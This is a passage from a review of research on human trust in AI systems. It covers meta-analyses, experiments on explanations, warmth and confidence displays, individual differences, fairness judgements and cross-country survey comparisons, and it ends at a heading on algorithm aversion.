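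The same assumption implies that trust can stay too low permanently. Trust settles, on average, at the level where expected gains equal expected losses. For a system that is right 90% of the time, this is where

0.9 × 0.1 × (100 − trust) = 0.1 × 0.3 × trust

which gives a trust of 75. The numbers are invented, but any model in which errors count for more than successes will have this tendency.

Telling people why a system fails can help them trust it again. *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which participants at first considered a decision aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, much as participants in experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues avoided algorithms they had seen err. Participants who knew why the aid might make mistakes trusted it and relied on it more, even when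 the aid did not deserve that trust.

**How much performance matters**

In Yu's analysis, the AI's performance correlated more strongly with trust as an attitude (0.28) than with trust as behaviour (0.14), but this difference was not statistically significant in a further test. The correlation was also larger in correlational studies (0.36) than in experiments (0.15). People who already trust a system may rate its performance more highly, which would inflate the correlation in correlational studies but not in experiments.

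Yu also found that trust was much more closely related to perceived ability (0.70) than to performance (0.24). Users can respond only to the performance they notice. Perceived ability is also close to trust in meaning, and many questionnaires ask about both. A 2025 review of healthcare research, *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, likewise concludes that perceived trustworthiness often rises with actual trustworthiness but also depends on factors other than accuracy, such as the risk of the task and how the user thinks the system works.

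The correlations vary widely around the average of 0.24. Yu estimates that 80% of the true correlations lie between −0.09 and 0.56. If they follow a bell curve, about one in six is negative. They may vary partly because Yu's category includes ease of use and usefulness as well as accuracy and reliability.

Li and colleagues found that low error made no difference to acceptance. This may be because they compared AI with a human, and people who know that an AI rarely errs still don't know whether a human would err less. Their measure of capability does include that comparison, and it had a large effect. Li and colleagues also suggest that people may believe algorithms make the same mistakes systematically, while a human might get everything right.

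Better performance fairly consistently raises stated trust, and its effect on behaviour points the same way but seems weaker.

### Explanation and transparency

A bank can be transparent about which data its credit model uses, or about how the model turns that data into a score. It can also explain a particular decision, such as by telling an applicant that two missed payments lowered her score. All three might increase trust by reducing uncertainty. But an explanation might also reveal that the decision was based on bad reasons, in which case it should reduce trust.

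The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and colleagues argue that understandable models let users decide whether to trust them, and may lead to distrust (cited in Atf and Lewis, 2025, *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*). A rise in trust is therefore a poor test of an explanation unless researchers also know whether the system deserved more trust.

Atf and Lewis analyzed 90 of the 1,305 studies they found from 2017 to 2024. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). They call this moderate in their summary but weak in their analysis. "Weak" is the better description, because squaring the correlation suggests that explainability accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust.

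The studies had an I² of 78%, which means that most of the variation between their results was not due to chance. But the true correlations do not seem to differ very widely. Their estimated standard deviation is about 0.09, so nearly all should lie between roughly 0 and 0.4. The results are more consistent than the disputes about explanations would suggest, but they concern trust defined as confidence and predictability. Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust with questionnaires, and the other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation. It is unclear how those 30 yielded correlations.

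Controlled experiments give more mixed results than observational studies on whether transparency raises trust. Yu similarly found a correlation between transparency and trust of 0.47 in correlational studies and 0.25 in experiments, though the 0.47 estimate is very imprecise.

**When explanations changed stated trust**

Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied 103 students on an online course who had marked one another's work. An algorithm adjusted the marks to correct for harsh or generous markers. One group saw only their final mark. Another also read an explanation of how the algorithm worked, and a third saw the original marks and the adjustments as well. Kizilcec then asked the students how much they trusted the process.

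Among students who got the mark they expected, transparency did not affect their trust. Students who got a lower mark than expected trusted the process less, unless they had read the explanation without the extra detail. Adding the full detail removed this benefit, perhaps because it gave disappointed students something to dispute, such as an original mark that was higher than the final one.

This suggests that people mainly want explanations after an unwelcome surprise, and that more information is not always better. But the study had three groups of about 34 students, each divided again by whether the mark was disappointing. That leaves few people in each comparison, so it is hard to know how general the pattern is.

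Sometimes an explanation affects trust less than who built the system. Atf and Lewis describe a project in which Cech and Wagner worked with residents of a Vienna district on a tool that showed people their carbon footprint. Residents liked having details of the calculations, but the details hardly affected their experience or their intention to use the tool. They trusted it mainly because they knew that researchers, rather than a company seeking profit, had made it.

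**When explanations changed behaviour**

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran experiments with 3,800 participants. In the main task, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model that used either two or eight features of each apartment. Some participants could see how the model weighted the features, while others saw only the features and the predicted price.

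People who saw the inner workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. When the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, they were also less likely to notice and correct for it. The researchers suspect information overload, since participants who are focused on the model's weights may overlook an odd feature of the apartment.

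*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) measured both the accuracy of people's final decisions and how often they accepted an AI's recommendation. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as they were. Its help improved their decisions, but adding explanations brought no further improvement and made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

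If explanations make people accept a system's answers more often, whether those answers are right or wrong, the effect can look beneficial or harmful depending on how good the system is. Suppose a person and a system disagree on 100 cases with two possible answers, and the system is right in 60 of them. Without explanations, she switches to the system's answer 60% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. She gets 36 cases right by switching and 16 by keeping her own answer, for a total of 52. If explanations raise the switching rate to 70%, she gets 42 + 12 = 54 right.

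If the system had been right in only 40 of the cases, the same explanations would have reduced her right answers from 48 to 46. The explanations did not help her tell good advice from bad in either situation. An experimenter who tests only one of these systems may conclude that explanations improve decisions if it is the first, or worsen them if it is the second.

Explanations can also increase trust in a system's verdicts on false claims. Atf and Lewis report that explanations in a study by Ayoub and colleagues raised trust more for false claims than for true ones, and they see a danger of over-reliance. But people were right to trust the system if it correctly labelled the false claims as false. The result points to over-reliance only if people came to believe the claims or the system's labels were wrong.

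Recent studies have not settled how explanations and transparency affect trust. In the 2026 experiment *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations improved the overall score for appropriate reliance but did not help people overrule wrong advice. In the analysis by Li and colleagues, people tended to accept AI more when they could see what data it used, while seeing how it worked had no reliable effect. Both of these estimates are uncertain, and the second comes from only seven results, but they give experimenters reason to vary the two kinds of transparency separately.

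People who are given explanations fairly consistently report slightly more trust. The effects of explanations on reliance vary, and there is little evidence that they reliably help people reject wrong advice.

### Human-likeness and warmth

Soldiers in one bomb disposal unit named their robot Sgt. Talon, promoted it and gave it Purple Hearts, the medal for wounded American troops. Hancock and colleagues use this example to show how easily people can come to trust a machine.

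One explanation for such behaviour is that people treat computers as social actors. On this account, a human voice or conversational language triggers habits from dealing with people, often without any conscious belief that the machine is a person. A human-like system may then seem friendlier and more competent, but its flaws may also be more noticeable. A face that is almost human can seem eerie, an effect known as the uncanny valley, and a chatbot that talks fluently but misunderstands a simple remark may seem more alien than a plain search box.

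Research on how people judge one another suggests a second mechanism. Samson and Zaleskiewicz explain that people first judge whether a stranger's intentions are good or bad, and then whether the stranger can act on them. Psychologists call these judgements warmth and competence. They are close to benevolence and ability in the account by Mayer and colleagues.

**Conflicting results on human-likeness**

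The meta-analyses disagree about human-likeness. Yu found a positive correlation between human-likeness and trust (0.32), while Li and colleagues found that human-likeness reduced acceptance (−0.38). Hancock and colleagues grouped human-likeness with other robot attributes, including personality and how close the robot is to people. They found almost no correlation between these attributes and trust (0.03), but a moderate effect in experiments (d = 0.47).

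The findings may conflict partly because the teams asked different questions. Yu measured how far people perceive an AI as having human qualities, and people who like a system may credit it with more of them. Li and colleagues compared studies of human-like AI with other studies, and measured acceptance relative to a real human. People may judge an AI that imitates a person less favourably when they compare it with a real one. Li and colleagues' finding is also fragile, since it is based on 18 results and was statistically significant only after they took other factors into account.

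*Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a 2025 review, found four articles on human-like systems such as surgical robots and chatbots. All four linked human-like traits to greater trust among patients, and two attributed this to a feeling of social presence.

The 2026 review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* found mixed results in experiments on human-like features. A mismatch between a system's voice and appearance did not affect trusting behaviour, and human-like explanations did not affect trust. When a system was described as human, an effect on whether people took its advice appeared only after the researchers controlled for how competent it seemed. But a study of people who already used virtual assistants found that those who saw their assistant as more human-like also trusted its integrity more.

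The healthcare articles and the study of virtual assistants may reflect an effect that short experiments miss, such as a bond that forms over months. Alternatively, people who trust an assistant may come to see it as more human. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to assign people to assistants that differ in human-likeness and follow them over time.

**Warmth as good intentions**

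Samson and Zaleskiewicz tested the effect of warmth in a trust game, in which 400 US residents decided how many of their ten tokens to send to another player. Each participant first read a description of that player. The player was either a human or an AI agent, and either a "partner" who wanted what was best for the participant or an "opponent" who wanted what was best for itself. The description also rated the player's skill at the game as 1 or 10 out of 10.

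The researchers found that warmth mattered more for AI than for humans, while competence had a similar effect on both. They had expected warmth to matter more for humans and competence to matter more for AI.

| Other player | Average tokens sent, high warmth | Average tokens sent, low warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 6.31 | 4.85 |
| AI agent | 6.32 | 3.47 |

People sent as much to a well-meaning AI as to a well-meaning human. When the partner lacked warmth, they sent the human about 1.5 fewer tokens and the AI about 2.9 fewer. Samson and Zaleskiewicz suggest that people fear AI that pursues its own goals, perhaps because of warnings that it could turn against humanity, but they did not measure this fear. Participants may instead have expected a selfish human to return something out of fairness or embarrassment, and an AI to feel neither.

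The experiment measured behaviour and used real payments, but ten tokens were worth only ten pence. The difference between human and AI was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The small effect of competence is hard to interpret because an opponent's skill at this game could mean skill at keeping the money.

**Warmth as a friendly tone**

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) used "warmth" to mean a friendly tone. Their 407 British participants read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier, where experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve this, talked to a chatbot that argued against the experts, and then decided again.

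In one experiment, a chatbot made the same arguments to everyone. For half the participants it was warm, using greetings, emojis and praise for their questions. Independently of this, half received explanations that referred to their own job, studies or hobbies. Neither change had a detectable effect on participants' emotional trust in the chatbot or their trust in its competence.

Reliance hardly varied either. Depending on the version, between 54% and 60% of the participants who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the chatbot. Of the two kinds of trust, only trust in the chatbot's competence predicted reliance, and the relationship was modest (standardised coefficient 0.21, p = 0.04). Because participants rated their trust after their final decision, some may have justified following the chatbot by rating it as competent.

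Yazan and colleagues also measured persuasion, as the change in participants' confidence in the experts on a hundred-point scale. The neutral chatbot without personal references was the most persuasive. Adding only warmth or only personal references reduced the shift away from the experts by about seven points, but a chatbot with both was about as persuasive as the neutral one. The researchers suggest that praise and tailoring may have looked like attempts to persuade, or that emojis may have made the chatbot seem less competent.

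Tone may still matter. Participants rated even the neutral chatbot as fairly warm, at 4.49 out of 7, so more warmth may have added little. They also had no personal stake in an imaginary city's budget. Someone discussing a frightening symptom might respond more strongly to warmth.

The two 2026 experiments on warmth are compatible. A chatbot's compliment gives little information about whose interests the chatbot serves, whereas the description in the trust game stated this outright. A driver who knew that her navigation app was sending her past a sponsor's petrol station would have good reason to ignore its cheerful greeting.

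Studies disagree about how a system's human-likeness affects both stated trust and acceptance. In one experiment on warmth, good intentions raised behavioural trust, while in another, a friendly tone changed neither stated trust nor reliance.

### Displays of confidence and stated accuracy

Many systems can report how likely each answer is to be right, which could help users choose when to rely on them. Suppose a diagnostic aid is right on 80% of scans overall, but it reports 95% confidence on half of them and 65% on the other half, and both figures are accurate. A doctor who is right on 75% of the scans in each half could follow the aid on the first half and her own judgement on the second. She would then be right on 85% of scans, compared with 80% for the aid alone and 75% for her alone.

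Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) studied how confidence scores and explanations affect decisions that people make with an AI's help. The confidence scores led people to rely on the AI more when it was more likely to be right, but did not make their decisions more accurate overall. Knowing that an AI is unsure is of little use to people who are no better at the difficult cases themselves.

Words can affect trust in a similar way to numbers. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment in which a search engine built on a language model expressed uncertainty in the first person. This made people less willing to trust it and less likely to agree with its answers. Lower trust is welcome if the answers are doubtful, but would be harmful if the system hedged equally about everything.

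Confidence displays can also change behaviour without changing trust. In the robot experiment by Desai and colleagues, showing the robot's confidence affected when people took over the controls, regardless of how much they trusted it.

Stating a system's overall accuracy works differently, because it gives the user an expectation before she uses the system. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, found that a model's stated accuracy affected both how much people said they trusted it and how often they followed it, but that the effect depended on how accurate the model was when they used it. If a bank advertises a system as 95% accurate, the claim may do little to raise its staff's trust if they see the system fail in one case out of five.

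These experiments fairly consistently show that displays of confidence affect reliance, but the evidence that they improve final decisions is much weaker.

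## How trust varies with the person, the task and the country

Two people can use the same system and trust it to very different degrees. *Warmth, Competence, and the Determinants of Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compared 19 possible influences on trust in a survey of 2,187 people in China. Features of the AI mattered most, as they did in the early meta-analyses. But the user, the task and the country also matter, perhaps more in surveys about "AI" in general, where respondents have no particular system to judge.

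### Propensity to trust

Mayer and colleagues describe propensity to trust as a readiness to trust people in general. Researchers disagree about whether it extends to machines. If people treat machines much as they treat each other, those who trust other people should also trust machines. But if people turn to machines because other people have let them down, those with the lowest propensity to trust should trust machines most.

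*Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology* (2024) reports an online study in which 669 people answered the same questions about "humans" and about "automated technological systems". Readiness to trust people and readiness to trust machines correlated at 0.45 after correction for measurement error, so they share about a fifth of their variation. Participants also watched short videos of two robots. Their readiness to trust machines predicted how trustworthy they found the robots, and whether they would use them, better than their readiness to trust people did.

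Other studies found little or no link between people's general trust in others and their trust in AI. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, had 270 Americans read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical diagnosis app. The correlations between participants' general trust in people and their trust in these systems were 0.15, 0.02 and 0.06, and none was statistically significant. Montag, Klugah-Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Trust toward humans and trust toward artificial intelligence are not associated*, also found no link among 90 people.

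These results conflict less than they seem to, because the first study compared two general dispositions, whereas McGrath and colleagues compared a general disposition with trust in one system. Among participants who read about a car that had performed well, readiness to trust machines correlated at 0.67 with trust in the car. Trust in people correlated at 0.45 with readiness to trust machines. If trust in people affects trust in the car only through this readiness, the two should correlate at 0.45 × 0.67, or 0.30, and the actual correlation in this group was 0.27. The same calculation gives 0.18 for the assistant, where the actual correlation was 0.21, and 0.24 for the medical app, where it was 0.23.

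The match is this close partly by luck, since each group had only about 45 people. But it shows that a real, indirect link between trust in people and trust in a system could easily be too weak for a small study to detect.

When the system had performed badly, people's readiness to trust machines hardly mattered (correlations between −0.09 and 0.15). Trusting people seem to give a system the benefit of the doubt until they see a reason not to.

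Two further complications make studies of propensity hard to compare. *Trust in the Danger Zone* found that questionnaires meant to measure people's disposition towards robots can give such inconsistent results that they can't all reflect one underlying trait. Whether someone trusts AI more than people also depends on which people the researchers ask about. *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?* (Zhang, Jing and Gu, 2026) found that respondents in both China and the United States trusted AI less than people close to them but more than distant people, such as strangers.

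### Expertise and AI literacy

Experts in a task tend to rely less on algorithms. Logg and colleagues found that professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. They may have discounted the advice because they were confident in their own judgement rather than because they distrusted the algorithm.

Knowledge of AI has less consistent effects, partly because some researchers measure knowledge and others measure confidence. For *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries*, Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,259 users of smart technology or AI applications. In nine of the 12 countries, people who felt confident about learning to use AI trusted it more, although the link was modest (standardised coefficients from 0.07 to 0.20).

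Tests of what people actually know about AI can give the opposite result. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who knew less about AI were more open to using it. The researchers suggest this is because AI seems more magical to people who don't know how it works.

Knowledge may also make people more selective about when they trust algorithms. Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues, in *Factors Influencing Trust in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied 1,921 people from 20 countries. Those with more statistical literacy trusted algorithms less in high-stakes situations, but more in low-stakes situations where the algorithm was familiar. This resembles what Lee and See call specificity, where trust depends on the particular function. The team recommends promoting statistical and AI literacy, but their results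 can't show that teaching people statistics would change their trust, because people who are good at statistics may differ from others in other ways.

### Personality, age and gender

Personality studies disagree about how openness to new experiences relates to trust. *Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology* describes a study of automated driving by Li and colleagues, in which more open people trusted the automation less and took over the controls more often. Kraus and colleagues found no link between openness and trust in automated driving. In *Trust Toward Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, Oksanen, Savela and colleagues (2020) asked 1,077 Americans to play a trust game with imagined opponents and found that more open people trusted robots and AI more.

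Openness could raise or lower trust. An open person may be curious about a new robot but may also enjoy demanding tasks, and so dislike handing over the driving. Some of the findings may also be due to chance. A researcher who tests five personality traits against three measures of trust runs 15 tests. If none of the traits has an effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result is about 54%.

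Kraus and colleagues found that extraverted and agreeable people trusted other people more, and that people who trusted others more also trusted automated driving more. More neurotic people felt less affinity for technology, which was associated with lower trust. If personality affects trust mostly through such intermediate steps, its overall effect on trust in a given system will usually be small.

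Age and gender also have inconsistent effects. In the first experiment by McGrath and colleagues, age, gender and education together explained no more than 3% of the variation in whether people intended to use each system. Large surveys, including those by Gillespie and colleagues described below, tend to find somewhat higher trust among younger people. Both results can be right, because a survey of thousands will detect a correlation of 0.1 that a study with 90 people per system will usually miss.

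The effect of gender can reverse between studies. In *Trusting Robocop*, Gallimore and colleagues (2019) showed 200 people a video of a security robot that used a non-lethal weapon on a visitor. Women trusted the robot more than men did. Kuo and colleagues (2009) studied reactions to a robot that measured blood pressure and found that men had more positive attitudes towards healthcare robots than women did.

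Averaging these two results might suggest that gender makes no difference, although it mattered in both studies. However, the type of robot may not explain the reversal. The first study used a video and asked about trust, whereas participants in the second met the robot and reported more general attitudes.

### Stakes, subjectivity and moral content

Higher stakes alone are not a reason to prefer a human to an algorithm, even though it seems natural to trust an algorithm less when more is at stake. If a diagnostic system misses 4% of tumours and a doctor misses 6%, the system is the better choice whether the tumours are minor or deadly. Someone who still wants the doctor must doubt the figures, doubt that they apply to her case, or want something besides accuracy, such as a person who takes responsibility.

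Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, studied the second kind of doubt. They offered about 200 business students a free assessment of their stress levels. 40% signed up when a doctor would make the diagnosis and about 26% when a computer would, although the students learned that both had been equally accurate in the past.

The researchers attribute this reluctance to "uniqueness neglect", people's fear that an algorithm will overlook what is different about them. In their other experiments, people who saw themselves as more unusual were more reluctant to use medical AI. The reluctance disappeared when participants chose for an average person, when the AI tailored its care to the patient, or when it only advised the doctor who made the decision.

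This fear is sometimes reasonable. A system that is right for 90% of patients may do much worse for those with a rare condition, and you can't see this from the overall figure. But most people can't be medically unusual, and doctors also apply general rules to individuals. The experiments also predate chatbots that ask about a patient's history, and people may think these are less likely to ignore their individual circumstances.

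Castelo and colleagues found that people trusted algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective. This could be because such tasks, like choosing a joke or a partner, have no agreed right answer, so people can't easily check a system's record. They may also think that the task needs feelings or intuition. Moral decisions raise the further questions of whether the system has acceptable values and who is responsible for the result. An accurate forecast of reoffending, for example, doesn't determine how much risk justifies keeping someone in prison.

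Stakes may affect people's worries more than the way they decide whom to trust. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, September 2026) reports an experiment in which 285 Americans each rated four pieces of financial advice on matters such as credit card debt, travel insurance and emergency savings. The eight scenarios covered every combination of high and low stakes, high and low uncertainty about future events, and advice that was easy or hard to check against an established principle. The researchers wrote each piece of advice in the style of an AI assistant, a financial planner or an online community, but kept the recommendation the same.

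High stakes increased participants' concern that the advice was harmful or misleading by 0.44 standard deviations, but reduced their trust in it by only about 0.1. Greater uncertainty made them more likely to think the advice acknowledged risks. Neither stakes nor uncertainty clearly changed which judgements predicted trust. At every level of both, participants mainly trusted advice they rated as high in quality.

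This is weak evidence that stakes don't matter. Participants were judging advice to a fictional person, so even a "high-stakes" mistake had no consequences for them. They also rated quality and trust together, which may have inflated the link between the two. Each combination had only one scenario, so the study compared four high-stakes stories with four low-stakes ones, which may have differed in other ways.

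### How decision subjects judge algorithms

Accuracy is a smaller part of what people care about when a decision is about them. A rejected job applicant may accept that a hiring algorithm predicts performance well and still feel wronged by it. Psychologists who study procedural justice have found that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily if they could give their side and felt treated with respect.

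Participants in the experiment by Lee (2018), described earlier, also explained their ratings. For hiring and evaluating staff, they thought the algorithm lacked the intuition to judge people, and some found being evaluated by a machine dehumanising. A good evaluation from a manager could also feel like recognition. For assigning work, they credited the algorithm with efficiency and objectivity, and the manager with authority.

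Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, found that people thought personnel decisions were less fair when an algorithm made them than when a human made identical decisions. They attribute this to a belief that algorithms reduce people to numbers and ignore context. Their evidence is more persuasive than vignettes alone because it includes a large experiment inside a real organisation. The findings suggest that removing bias from an algorithm may not make it seem fair, because employees may still object that it ignores context.

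People judge policing in a similar way. In *Artificial fairness?*, Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues (2021) found that people considered a police decision less fair and less appropriate when an algorithm made it than when an officer did. But seeing an algorithm succeed increased support for police use of algorithms in general. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* also reports more scepticism where AI seems to replace human judgement or threaten civil liberties, as in surveillance, than where it helps professionals, as in medical diagnosis. Most people who answer such surveys have never been suspects, so their answers may not reflect the views of people the police stop often.

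The outcome also affects how fair a decision seems. In an experiment by Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), participants rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour. The outcome affected their ratings more than being told that the algorithm was biased against some groups. Perceived fairness is a poor guide to whether an algorithm is fair, because the people it favours may not object to its bias.

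Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested ways of making a loan decision seem fairer to 267 participants. Explanations improved participants' view of the information they received, and a way to contest the decision improved their view of the procedure. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight helped. Knowing that an employee reviews the algorithm's decisions may do little for an applicant who has no way to tell that employee what the algorithm missed.

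It is unclear how far these findings apply outside the West. Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2022) reviewed 58 studies of how fair people think algorithmic decisions are, and almost all the evidence came from Western democracies. The studies also defined and measured fairness in many different ways, so Starke and colleagues could not determine when people consider algorithms fairer than humans.

### Differences between countries

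The largest recent survey of trust in AI, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covered 48,340 people in 47 countries. It was conducted online between November 2024 and January 2025 and funded by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. Of those surveyed, 46% were willing to trust AI systems and 66% used AI regularly. About three in five people in emerging economies trusted AI, compared with about two in five in advanced economies.

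The survey avoids some of the vagueness of questions about "AI" by giving respondents a definition and randomly assigning each of them to questions about generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in human resources or AI in general. The team also found that people had become less trusting and more worried since its 2022 survey of 17 countries, as use of AI grew. A later Euronews article, *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026), describes surveys in Europe and the United States in which the public was more wary of AI than impressed by it. People also distrusted the executives promoting it.

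A review of more than 500 studies shows similarly wide differences between countries. With scores converted to a hundred-point scale, average initial trust ranged from about 47 in Spain to 80 in Malaysia. China averaged 70, the United States 61 and Germany 55.

Some of these gaps are hard to believe. Norway scored 80 and Denmark 56, although the two countries are culturally and economically similar. The review included only two studies from Norway and three from Denmark, so the gap may reflect the systems and participants studied. Even the averages for larger countries depend on what researchers chose to study. Among the most common applications, the American studies were mainly about healthcare and the Indian ones mainly about shopping, so a difference between the two countries' scores could reflect how much people trust those applications.

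### Why country averages are hard to compare

A survey that asks everyone the same questions avoids this last problem, but it can still reach different kinds of people in different countries. An online survey in a country where many people are offline will mostly reach younger, richer and more urban residents, who may be keener on technology. Gillespie and colleagues report that people over 65 were slightly under-represented in eight countries and that respondents in three were more urban than the population.

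The survey by Cvetkovic and colleagues shows how serious this problem can be. The table gives average trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Country | Recruiting company | Average age | Trust in AI | Trust in companies developing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Dynata | 40 | 4.55 | 4.59 |
| South Africa | Dynata | 37 | 4.45 | 4.37 |
| Japan | Dynata | 47 | 3.81 | 3.93 |
| Portugal | Dynata | 45 | 3.79 | 3.84 |
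| Australia | Dynata | 44 | 3.45 | 3.64 |
| United States | Dynata | 44 | 3.42 | 3.44 |
| Finland | Norstat | 49 | 3.37 | 3.21 |
| Italy | Norstat | 51 | 3.28 | 3.16 |
| Poland | Norstat | 51 | 3.22 | 3.16 |
| France | Norstat | 51 | 3.19 | 3.15 |
| Germany | Norstat | 52 | 3.14 | 3.06 |
| Ireland | Norstat | 52 | 3.01 | 2.97 |

Trust was higher in every country where Dynata recruited the participants than in any country where Norstat did. Europeans may be less trusting, since the Norstat countries are all European, but Portugal, the only European country that Dynata covered, scored well above the other six. The Dynata participants were also younger on average. These averages alone don't show how much of the gap comes from the countries and how much from the recruitment.

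**Response styles** are habits of answering that have little to do with the question. Some people tend to agree with any statement, some choose the ends of a scale and others stay near the middle. Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995) found that students in Japan and Taiwan chose the midpoint more often than American students, who chose extreme answers more often. This hardly affected comparisons of averages in their data, but it could matter more for trust in AI. Most averages in the table are below the midpoint of 4, so a habit of choosing the middle would raise a country's average. Japan ranks third, and its answers varied the least of any country's, as one would expect if many respondents stayed near the middle.

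A habit of agreeing with survey statements could also explain part of the high trust in Brazil and South Africa. The survey included complaints, such as that new technologies make people do things they don't want to do. Brazilians and South Africans scored lower for autonomy than Germans, Finns and the Irish, which suggests that they agreed with these complaints more. They may feel both more trust and more pressure from technology, or they may agree more readily with any survey statement.

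Translation can also change what a question measures. French, for example, uses *confiance* for both trust and confidence. Gillespie et al. and Cvetkovic et al. both used back-translation, in which a second translator translates the question back into the original language so that researchers can compare the two versions. This catches mistakes, but a correct translation may still sound stronger or more personal than the original.

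Statisticians therefore test for **measurement invariance**, which means that people with the same attitude give the same answers whichever country they live in. Suppose Germans and Brazilians trust AI equally, but the Portuguese wording is easier to agree with and adds half a point to each answer, so Brazilians appear more trusting. With several questions, researchers can often detect the problem, because the gap between the countries will be larger on some questions than on others. Cvetkovic and colleagues asked only one question about trust in AI, so they couldn't test for invariance.

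The structure of trust can vary too. *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) started from Lee and See's three bases of trust: performance, process and purpose. People's answers after using a product fitted three dimensions, but their answers about initial trust fitted only two. Both sets of answers came from Chinese participants, so culture alone can't explain the difference. People may need to use a product before they can separate, say, how well it works from how it works. A comparison between a country where most people use AI and one where few do may therefore involve two somewhat different attitudes.

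People with high trust in AI may also be highly concerned about it. In *Beyond Risk Reduction*, Ding, Wu and Wang (2026) analysed in-home interviews with 10,294 Chinese adults, which avoid the bias of online surveys towards frequent internet users. People who were generally more willing to trust automated technology saw more benefits in AI but also more risks. A high trust score in China therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people think AI is safe.

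Researchers can reduce some of these problems by asking everyone to rate the same described system, such as a chatbot that gives two wrong answers in ten. If respondents in one country rate this chatbot half a point higher than respondents elsewhere, the researchers can adjust for the difference. Comparing a country with its own earlier results also helps, because its language and response styles change slowly. The evidence that trust has declined since 2022 is therefore more convincing than a ranking of countries.

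### Trust in companies and regulators

People in some countries may trust AI more because they trust the companies that build it and the authorities that regulate it. Evidence from within countries is compatible with this. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* describes Liu and colleagues' study of fully automated driving. People who trusted the manufacturers and the government agencies that regulate them differed from others in the benefits and risks they saw and in their willingness to accept the technology. In their earlier survey of 17 countries, Gillespie and colleagues found that confidence in institutions and safeguards was the strongest predictor of trust in AI. But these are correlations, and a generally optimistic person may trust companies, regulators and AI alike.

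Across countries, average trust in AI correlates almost perfectly with average trust in the companies developing it (0.98 for the 12 pairs of averages in the table). This doesn't show that trust in those companies explains the differences between countries, because trust in social media giants correlates with trust in AI almost as strongly (0.97), and Facebook's reputation is unlikely to determine trust in AI in general. More likely, something else raises or lowers all three answers, such as enthusiasm for technology, response styles or how participants were recruited.

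Respondents distinguished to some extent between AI, AI companies and social media giants. They trusted social media giants least in every country. Confidence about learning to use AI was associated with trust in AI in nine countries, but with trust in AI companies in only three and with trust in social media giants in none. So the answers don't all measure the same attitude, even though the country averages rise and fall together.

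Trust in AI was lower in countries where more people trusted one another (*r* = −0.35). *On the relationship between interpersonal trust and trust in artificial intelligence* (2026) reported this after combining the data from Gillespie and colleagues with the World Values Survey for 38 countries. The study suggests that AI may substitute for officials and institutions that people find untrustworthy. Zhang and colleagues cite related research in which people from more corrupt countries more strongly preferred algorithms to human decision-makers.

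A country with more trust between people can have less trust in AI, even though individuals who trust other people tend to trust machines more. Suppose that in one country, people who trust others rate their trust in AI at 65 out of 100 and everyone else rates it at 60, while in a second country the figures are 50 and 45. If most people in the second country trust others and few in the first do, the second country will have more trust between people but less trust in AI.

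The substitution explanation is plausible, but national wealth is a strong alternative explanation. Richer countries tend to have more trust between people and less trust in AI, and they differ from poorer ones in many other ways, including age, job security and experience of technology. The correlation of −0.35 across 38 countries accounts for only about 12% of the variation, and wealth might explain some or all of that correlation.

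Finland's institutions function well, but it scores lower in the table than it would if such institutions were enough to make people trust AI. Trust may depend instead on whether people believe that the authorities will protect them from AI in particular. Ding and colleagues suggest that trust in a government that regulates AI could make Chinese people more willing to accept AI's risks, but this is their interpretation and they did not test it.

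Trust in companies and regulators correlates with the differences between countries in trust in AI, but nobody has yet shown that it explains them. A better test would follow the same people before and after a change that affects only some countries, such as a new AI regulator or a scandal at an existing one. If trust in the regulator changed first and trust in AI followed, while neither changed in neighbouring countries, the case that trust in institutions explains the differences would be much stronger.

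## Whether people prefer human or machine judgement

Algorithm aversion means preferring human judgement to an algorithm's, in the strict sense even when the algorithm performs better. Algorithm appreciation is the opposite preference. Each term became popular through a paper with that term in its title. The papers' experiments conflict much less than their titles suggest, because the aversion paper is mainly about how people react after seeing an algorithm make errors, while the appreciation paper is about how they treat an algorithm before seeing any.

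### Seeing an algorithm err

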